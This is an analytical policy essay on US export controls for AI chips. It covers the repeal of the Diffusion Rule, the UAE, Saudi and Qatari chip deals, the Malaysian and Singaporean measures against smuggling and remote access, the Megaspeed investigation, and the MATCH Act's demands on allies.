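Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners said they were concerned and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The split also fitted badly with the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely from Germany to Poland. CSIS thinks Washington chose countries partly for how well they could enforce export controls, which may explain why strong supporters of US security policy were left out.

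In Asia, CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Malaysia's data centres had a capacity of 100 megawatts in 2023 and were on course for about 3,500 by 2027. India's complaint was more about dependence. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, pointed out that a middle-group country would have to align its export policy with Washington's to get more computing power, and that the basis for the allocations was unclear.

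The Gulf states had reasons both to welcome the rule and to oppose it. They had needed US licences for advanced chips since October 2023, so the rule would have made small purchases easier for them. CSIS thought that the UAE would welcome the clarity and that it was well placed to have its companies validated. But a cap of 50,000 chips was far below what either the UAE or Saudi Arabia wanted.

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to exceed the 7 per cent limit. According to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), the rule arguably made expansion abroad easier for a few companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft still publicly asked the new administration in February 2025 to remove the caps on the middle group. Anthropic, an AI developer that buys large amounts of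 computing power, supported the rule and wanted the small-order exemption tightened.

Several critics thought the rule would backfire. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that a two-tier world order was likely to produce the opposite of what Washington intended. CSIS expected some middle-group countries to build on open models, many of them Chinese, and to rely less on American technology over time. But CSIS conceded that Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon, and a memory shortage still limits Huawei's output in 2026. The objection is therefore weak for the three years the caps covered, though it would be much stronger if caps lasted a decade.

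### The repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a risk research company, BIS said the rule imposed burdensome regulation and damaged diplomacy by giving countries "second-tier status". BIS also issued guidance that day on preventing diversion and on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

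The rule itself remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, during which a data-centre company in Poland, for example, had only a press release to assure it that the rule would not be enforced. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

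BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. It also kept an exception, which Morrison Foerster identify as important, that lets companies send chips abroad without a licence for development, production and storage, except to countries under an arms embargo. Without that exception, ordinary steps such as packaging and testing could need licences.

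The same document restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries and added new ones for five more, mostly in Southeast Asia.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Trump landed in Riyadh on the day BIS dropped the rule. Nvidia announced it would supply 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state investment fund, as a first step towards several hundred thousand chips over five years. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president presented plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Even if these had all been H100s, one year's imports would have been ten times the rule's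 three-year cap.

Both countries promised large investments in the United States. The UAE had already pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, and raised this to nearly $1 trillion in November. These sums cover far more than AI and depend on later decisions, so they can't be read as the price of the chips. The UAE also made a new, more specific promise to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its national security regulations further with those of the United States and to prevent diversion.

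The licences took months. Microsoft said it received some in September 2025 for its own data centres in the UAE. In October, Bloomberg reported the first licences for Nvidia under the May agreement, issued after the UAE had made plans for matching investment. These were for American companies operating in the UAE, not for G42. On 19 November, six months after Trump's visit, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy chips. *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a compilation by the software company iFynx, gives the terms as up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that the buyers met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

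Measured by TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the old country cap. But the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a validated company up to 270,000 H100s by the end of 2026. The first approvals for G42 and Humain were therefore each about half of what the abandoned rule would have allowed, provided the companies passed its security checks.

Humain has been slow to install Nvidia's newest chips. By late August 2026 it was serving customers with AMD's MI355X chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced plans to add up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 27,000 Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the Blackwell chips would start to arrive in the last quarter of 2026, a year after the authorisation. About 50 of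 the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

On 10 July 2026 BIS announced that the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the country would no longer need licences for AI chips and servers (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). The Commerce Department said that the UAE had "played a key role" during the US–Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and also cited trade and Emirati investment in the United States. Less than eight months earlier, G42 had been limited to 35,000 chips.

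Qatar followed in November 2026 with an agreement that reportedly allows 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third would go to the state-backed company Qai and the rest to data centres run by American companies. The security terms are unpublished, and iFynx found no confirmed sale.

### A general rule or separate deals?

The Diffusion Rule was meant to be predictable. BIS published the caps three years ahead so that companies could plan, and any buyer could read what it had to do to get more chips. Under the deals, a buyer has to wait for negotiations whose terms may never be made public and whose outcome can depend on a war or a summit. But a published rule still depends on the government's commitment to it, and this one never reached its compliance date. G42 ended up with better access than the rule offered, though it couldn't have planned on that in May 2025.

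The deals give Washington more leverage over a buyer's ties with China than the Diffusion Rule did, at least while chips are still to be delivered. Washington had used licences for such leverage before the rule. In 2023 and 2024, under US pressure, G42 agreed to phase out Huawei equipment and sold its investments in Chinese companies, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. The rule offered a government only another 50,000 H100s for aligning its export controls with those of the US, which is little to a country that wants 500,000 chips a year.

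However, the United States can easily use that leverage for other goals. The reasons Freifeld quotes for the July change concern Iran, trade and investment. Once a buyer no longer needs licences, the United States can punish closer ties with China only by withdrawing that privilege from a partner it needs for other purposes.

Deals with named buyers also invite suspicion of favouritism. The July rule promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) recounts that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick testify about it. The payment doesn't prove that MGX bought favourable treatment, but a rule that named no companies would not have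 raised that suspicion.

The number of chips that end up serving Chinese users against the rules is the number a country imports multiplied by the share that leaks. The Diffusion Rule limited imports, while the deals use inspections and reporting to try to limit the share that leaks. A country that imports 50,000 chips and loses 10 per cent of them leaks 5,000, and so does one that imports 500,000 and loses 1 per cent. If a deal allows ten times as many chips, the share that leaks must therefore fall to a tenth for the number of leaked chips to stay the same.

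That may be achievable at a huge campus where an American company runs most of the machines, since inspectors know where the chips should be. It is harder across dozens of small importers. Under the Diffusion Rule, thirty front companies that each ordered 1,700 H100s could have brought in 51,000 without a licence, more than the cap for the whole country. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warned in 2025 that separate government deals could fragment the controls and make diversion to China easier. The Gulf deliveries are too recent to show whether that warning was right. Counting machines also doesn't detect remote access by Chinese users, which BIS addressed in November 2026 through a general rule that includes the Gulf.

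The best argument for a general rule is that it limits the damage when officials misjudge a buyer, and that a foreign government can't win an exemption by offering unrelated favours. The best argument for deals is that they put the strictest conditions on the few buyers that matter most, without treating Poland as a second-class ally. I think a negotiated agreement with published security terms is better than a uniform cap for a five-gigawatt campus. A general rule is more practical for everyone else, because the United States can't negotiate with more than a hundred governments.

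### Why the rule was dropped

The change of administration explains most of the repeal. Allies and chip companies made much the same complaints before and after the inauguration. Biden's officials issued the rule despite these objections, after ten months of consulting companies and foreign governments, while the new administration accepted them.

The change of president was probably not enough on its own, however. Trump's officials left the rule alone for almost four months, and in April they tightened controls by banning the H20, so they were not simply opposed to chip restrictions. The compliance date forced a decision in mid-May, and the Gulf trip made it awkward to keep a cap that the planned Emirati imports would have exceeded many times over. Outside pressure therefore probably affected the timing.

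Company lobbying is hard to separate from pressure by the Gulf governments, because Nvidia and those governments wanted the same sales. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US partners together, and BIS's stated reasons for rescinding the rule reflect both.

The effects of the repeal suggest that Gulf pressure was not its main cause. It immediately freed Poland and Switzerland from the caps without requiring anything specific in return, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences under the older rules and waited months for them. Gulf money and diplomacy had much more influence on the later agreements.

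## Southeast Asia: licences for shipments and for rented computing power

Until November 2026, companies could in practice ship American AI chips to Malaysia and Singapore without a US licence. Smugglers used both countries as a route to China. Chinese companies also rented computing power in Malaysian data centres, a practice US rules did not clearly forbid. The United States now restricts such rentals worldwide and requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

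### Why the chips pass through Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia tests and packages about 13 per cent of the world's chips, many of them in Penang, where American companies have had plants since the 1970s. More recently, it has become a place to run AI chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in Malaysian data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and the government has approved 117 projects. Many are in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019 to save land and electricity.

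Singapore matters more as a billing location than as a destination for chips. Nvidia billed customers there for about 18 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 but shipped less than 2 per cent of its sales there. Multinational companies often send their invoices through Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere. This makes it hard to tell from the invoices where the chips went, but the gap does not prove smuggling.

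### Renting chips instead of buying them

Since October 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. They did not need one to rent time on someone else's chips, because export controls cover goods, software and technology, and BIS had treated computing over a network as a service. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes Republican congressman Michael Lawler's complaint that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The House of Representatives has passed his bill to extend them to remote access.

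The *Wall Street Journal* described two such arrangements in 2025, and in both the chips stayed outside China. In one, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. In the other, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta and arranged to rent them to a Shanghai company, INF Tech.

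Renting leaves the United States with some control, since the owner of the chips can end the lease. But the customer can take the trained model home, and ending the lease afterwards does not undo the training.

BIS no longer accepts that all the earlier rentals were lawful. In its November rule, it makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies. Some operators who thought their business was legal may therefore have to defend its legality.

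### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister told the *Financial Times* that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. In early July, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement. The timing suggests that Malaysia hoped to avoid the American rule. No such rule appeared for another sixteen months.

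Malaysia requires a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips, as Tan (2026) explains in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. It does not require a permit to import them.

That omission makes the rule hard to enforce. An inspector who wants to know how many chips have left illegally would have to calculate

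chips imported − chips still in the country − chips exported with a permit.

Malaysia's permit system supplies only the last of these numbers. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't tell whether any are missing unless they know how many arrived.

### Singapore's prosecutions

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people for lying about shipments, which is an offence under its own law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia.

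By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud over server purchases, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from the Ministry of Home Affairs. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Although these charges don't depend on US law, they can deter smugglers. But prosecutors need evidence of a false statement, so they can't use these charges against a seller who told the truth about a shipment that the United States forbids, or against a data centre that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer.

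### The trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States on 26 October 2025, during Trump's visit to Kuala Lumpur. The agreement set a 19 per cent US tariff on most Malaysian goods. Its article on export controls would oblige Malaysia to align with the unilateral US export controls in force and to ensure that Malaysian companies do not backfill or undermine them. This commitment is more specific than the published promises the United States obtained from the European Union, South Korea or Taiwan.

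A separate article deals with US restrictions on imports from third countries. If the United States notifies Malaysia of such a restriction, Malaysia must adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect", or agree on a timetable for one, to address a shared economic or security concern. The article covers only imports, though people sometimes quote "equivalent restrictive effect" as if it applied to chip exports.

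Neither article binds Malaysia unless the agreement is in force, which requires both governments to complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. They had not done so by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs Malaysia had been bargaining over. The agreement's standing has been in doubt since. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that American conditions on chips were "subject to the existing agreements" but said the negotiations were still under way, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

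The export control clause is therefore better evidence of what Washington wants than of what Malaysia must do now. It also can't be the reason for the permit rule, which Malaysia introduced three months before signing.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

The published estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI estimated that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in the three months after the United States banned the H20.

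These figures measure different things over different periods, and none covers Southeast Asia alone. They also exclude rented computing power, which customers can use without smuggling chips. Even the lowest estimates show that some diversion happens, but the ranges are too wide to show whether the Malaysian and Singaporean measures reduced it.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the case would involve more than 7,300 chips.

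### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it also sent Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) refers to reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies breaking US export rules. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

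The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore's police and customs started their own inquiry in February 2025. The police want to know whether servers that companies bought and exported through Singapore to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared.

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US officials inspected the company in Singapore that month, and Singapore learned of their interest in it only then. Police interviewed Huang on the day of the inspection and took her passport. In February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence to charge her over the declarations. They warned her for providing inaccurate information about her role, gave back her passport and barred her from returning to Singapore. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, though US intelligence reportedly believed she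 was a Chinese agent.

The US Commerce and Justice departments present the inspection as joint work with Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, however, writes that its police have received little help from American authorities in getting information from Supermicro, the US company that supplied servers, despite asking repeatedly since July 2025. If that is right, evidence that might settle whether the servers went to China is in the United States, and American authorities have not obtained it for Singapore.

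On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, apparently ending a freeze of more than a year on new additions. Liang (2026) writes in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that BIS will probably refuse licences for American companies to deal with them. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, does not accuse the companies of having diverted anything. BIS can list a company because of a risk, so the listing does not prove the main allegation.

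The Megaspeed case explains the timing of the November rule better than the idea behind it. Members of Congress had been trying to restrict remote access since at least 2025, and the Commerce Department had been looking into Megaspeed for two years without changing the rules. The case may also have influenced which countries the rule names. According to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026), the listed companies are spread across Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The rule names those four countries and Brazil.

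### The two controls of November 2026

Chips sent to Southeast Asia may not stay there, and Chinese companies can use them remotely even if they do. The rule is a response to both problems. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

| | Shipments to five countries | Computing power for Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Worldwide |
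| What needs a licence | Exporting advanced AI chips and servers to these countries, or transferring them there | Supplying chips that the seller knows a data centre will use to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to the customers covered |
| Whom it targets | Buyers without a US headquarters or US parent | Customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
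| Main exclusion | US-headquartered users, if the supplier reports the transactions | Commercial recommendation systems |

BIS chose the five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the reports for American users are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor without waiting for licences, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for them. European and Japanese companies in Johor also have to apply, although their home countries are close US partners.

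The exclusion for American companies does not apply to the second control. If an American company rents enough computing power in Johor to a Chinese customer, the chips still need a licence.

For the second control, total processing performance is added up across the chips that serve the customers covered. With H100s, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The limit is only 200 GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, which would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta have a TPP of roughly 40,000 each, or about 92 million in total, nearly eight times the limit.

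An operator can still do something useful below the limit. Repeating DeepSeek's V3 training run of 2.8 million chip-hours on 760 H100s would take

2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months. V3 is two years old, however, and a company that needs five months to repeat it on rented chips is far from the frontier.

The obvious way around the limit is to rent 750 chips in each of ten places. BIS anticipated this by adding up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as if they were one. This should work fairly well against a company training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, which would make the sites count as linked. It should work less well against a company that only runs a finished model for its users, because ten separate sites can each hold a copy of the model and answer different users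 without communicating.

The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and then offers them to a Chinese company, that change can require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The de minimis rule does not exempt the chips, because they stay under US control even when a foreign manufacturer builds them into a larger product.

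Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS is relying on the operator's need for more chips, so the threat is strong against a growing company but weaker against one that already has all the chips it wants, at least until they break or become obsolete.

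The exemption for recommendation systems, which choose what users of online shops and social media see, could be large because Chinese internet companies run some of the world's biggest. The same chips can train a language model overnight, so somebody would have to check how the customer uses them.

The new control is also somewhat inconsistent with US policy on the H200. The US has cleared Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies to buy these chips, but a Malaysian data centre would now need a licence to rent 800 of them to one of those companies.

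### Reactions in Malaysia and Singapore

Two days after the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres that they should comply and said the rules would give investors "clear direction". But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was asking American officials how the licences would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar calls for guidance for companies.

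After the Entity List announcement, Malaysia's investment agency advised every data centre operator not to host the seven listed companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. The advice goes beyond what Malaysian law required, and it would hurt Megaspeed because its subsidiary Speedmatrix installs its own servers in data centres that it rents from others.

Anwar has set a limit on this cooperation. On 1 December he said Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not accept similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere. He was apparently describing a separate demand, since the November rule concerns AI chips going into Malaysia, not chips made there, but his reasons apply to both. He said Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries, and mentioned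 a $15 billion project by Google. Malaysia also wants Chinese investment, and promising to exclude it would hurt the country far more than complying with a rule on Nvidia's chips.

Singapore has changed its position less. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the Megaspeed investigation would continue but that Singapore was looking for breaches of its own laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The government expects companies to take other countries' export controls into account and objects when they use Singapore to evade those controls by fraud. It has not promised to treat a breach of the November rule as an offence.

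### Who can enforce the rule?

Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that such a list would let officials track shipments in a public registry. The request came twenty months after the United States asked Malaysia to monitor those shipments. Malaysia could collect much of this information itself by requiring permits for imports, as it already does for exports.

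Johari also complained, fairly, in November that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips, and that it could not simply accuse them. Officials have since begun to review shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). American suppliers know whom they sold to, Malaysian customs can look for servers that left the country, and Singapore has the invoices and the companies' declarations, so none of the three governments alone can trace a server from the factory to its final user.

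BIS placed three of the seven listed Megaspeed companies in Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry counted two. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is probably Indonesian, because "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company.

The new licence requirement should help prevent diversion, because BIS will see who wants the chips before they ship. It will not help if the applicant is a front company with a clean record. BIS reportedly had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025, far too few to visit 117 data centre projects regularly.

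Rented computing power is even harder to police. Under the rule, operators should investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. An operator can recognise ByteDance, but may not know that a Singaporean start-up is reselling computing time to a company in Shanghai. The licence requirement also depends on what the supplier knows, which gives careless suppliers some protection and a reason not to ask about their customers.

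Stan reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or Entity List designations. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth about 233 billion ringgit, so it has more to lose from these measures than Singapore does from a few lost server sales. The threat gives Malaysia a good reason to cooperate, but punishing Malaysia would also hurt the American companies that package chips in Penang and run data centres in Johor.

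## The MATCH Act: requiring allies to adopt US controls

The United States has mostly asked allies privately for controls on chipmaking equipment, leaving each government to choose what to adopt and when. A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would set a deadline for allies to match the US controls. If an ally missed it, the US government would have to apply the controls to that ally's companies itself.

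Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the US House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors, half of them Democrats. The Senate version also has sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Chuck Schumer.

### Equipment, factories and servicing

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Baumgartner introduced it, contains two main controls. One covers certain equipment going anywhere in China, and the other covers almost anything going to certain Chinese factories.

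BIS and the State Department would decide which equipment to cover based on whether any "country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, makes a comparable product in high volume. The act would cover some machines from the start, including every immersion DUV machine, regardless of its overlay accuracy, and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM. Components also count as equipment.

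The factory control applies to any plant in China that makes advanced chips. It also applies to every plant run by Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker, whatever the plant makes. Suppliers could not send these plants any item that US export rules can be extended to cover, which could include ordinary pumps and valves. This would close the gap in Japan's rules that lets Japanese companies sell parts to Chinese toolmakers. An opening section without legal force names 15 Chinese companies, including Naura and nine lesser-known suppliers of chipmaking equipment or related systems.

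The bill's definition of servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. As introduced, the bill would require the US government to refuse all licences for servicing at the covered factories.

Both controls exempt existing plants owned and operated by companies from outside the countries of concern, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an and TSMC's in Nanjing.

### What happens at the deadline

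Allies would have 150 days after the bill became law to match the US controls. US officials would then have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had done so, or name those that had not. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards compliance.

An ally could use "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect" instead of copying the American rules. The Netherlands already requires licences for the immersion machines that ASML sells to China, so it could meet much of the equipment requirement by refusing those licences, without publishing a new rule.

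If an ally missed the deadline, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to the equipment that ally's companies export. The December 2024 equipment rule already provides much of the legal basis. BIS could remove that rule's exemption for exports from the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and other listed countries.

The United States could also restrict what foreign companies do with American components. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for DUV machines in San Diego, and US customs officers can stop a light source there much more easily than a finished machine in the Netherlands. The main alternative supplier is Japan's Gigaphoton, so this threat works better if Japan cooperates.

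A later version of the bill addresses servicing by citing General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule against dealing in goods that a person knows are involved in an export violation. BIS could argue that a Dutch engineer breaks this rule by repairing a machine that was exported in violation of US controls. The bill would also require BIS to write to the heads of the affected companies, which would make it harder for them to claim that they did not know the law.

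If an ally later complied, the US could lift its own controls on that ally's exports. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

### How the bill changed

Baumgartner offered a milder text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for a House Foreign Affairs Committee meeting on 22 April.

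| | As introduced | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for covered equipment | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with no set policy |
| Immersion DUV machines | All, named in the text | Apparently all, through references to the US control list |
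| Chinese companies | 15 named in the opening section; Huawei and Hua Hong also in the binding text | Huawei and Hua Hong no longer named; SMIC, YMTC and CXMT included by reference to an earlier law if US end-use or end-user controls restrict them |
| Chinese toolmakers | All | All |
| Existing foreign-owned plants | Exempt | Exempt |

The change on servicing probably matters most to ASML, because it would let officials allow some repairs at Chinese factories.

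The longer deadline would let China stockpile more machines. ASML expects to sell about 8.8 billion euros' worth of products in China this year. At that rate, China would buy

8.8 × 240 ÷ 365 ≈ 5.8 billion euros' worth

during the longest delay the first version allowed, and about 7.2 billion during the 300 days the committee version allowed. Chinese companies would surely try to buy faster than usual, as they did with HBM in December 2024.

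The committee version also addressed the secrecy of allied licensing by counting "licensing administration policies or practices" as a way of weakening a control. An ally therefore could not keep a strict rule while quietly approving most applications. US officials would need to see enough of the ally's licensing decisions to check this.

In June, Baumgartner proposed similar text for the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240 days, required consultation with allies over which equipment to cover and let officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential. That confidentiality could help a government worried about Chinese retaliation, much as the Netherlands and Japan benefited from leaving their January 2023 understanding unpublished.

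The Senate took up the bill and two others in July. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad. A newsletter republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reported that all three faced significant opposition from the technology industry. In August, Semafor reported that three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep the bills in the final defence legislation.

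As late as 8 December, it was unclear whether negotiators would include the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts in the defense bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait. But negotiators released the final text that evening, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) both reported that it included all three acts.

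News coverage describes the December version only loosely. Techkoll, citing the *South China Morning Post*, writes that it would press allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese chip factories. That sounds closer to the April ban than to the committee's licence requirement, but a short news summary may have left out the difference. The exemption for existing foreign-owned plants reportedly survived. The deadline is less certain. In late November, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) still gave it as 150 days, although Baumgartner's texts had allowed 240 since April.

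On 9 December the defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

### Can the allies legally comply?

Some people explain allied reluctance by saying that certain governments can control only items on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. Russia can veto changes to that list, so on this view those governments could not comply with the MATCH Act even if they wanted to.

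The record mostly contradicts this.

| Country | Controls beyond the Wassenaar list | Main legal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Immersion DUV machines and other equipment, since 2023 | No established way to ban all goods for a civilian chip factory |
| Germany | Quantum computers and some chip technology, since July 2024 | Similar, though the government can block individual transactions |
| Japan | 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since 2023, with later additions | Unlisted goods and general servicing, unless there is a weapons or military concern |
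| South Korea | Possible since August 2024, but not used for advanced chip technology by March 2025 | May need an agreement among several countries |
| Taiwan | Equipment going to China; Huawei and SMIC on its own entity list | Services, and unlisted goods without a weapons concern |

The EU's export control regulation lets member states such as the Netherlands and Germany control goods that have both civilian and military uses but are not on the EU's common list, for reasons of public security. It also lets one member state require licences for goods on another's national list, so Germany could help enforce a Dutch control. In September 2025 the European Commission expanded the common list to include items that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list, including chipmaking equipment.

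Germany matters to the bill because its companies make components for chipmaking machines. Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, and Trumpf makes the lasers that EUV machines use to generate light. The committee version directs officials to consider optics and lasers, and a country that makes a covered component counts as an allied supplier.

Taiwan is not a member of Wassenaar. Of the five, only South Korea had a law that fit the claim, and only until it was amended in August 2024. The amendment refers to multilateral cooperation, so a request from the US alone might not be enough, but an agreement among a few supplier countries probably would be.

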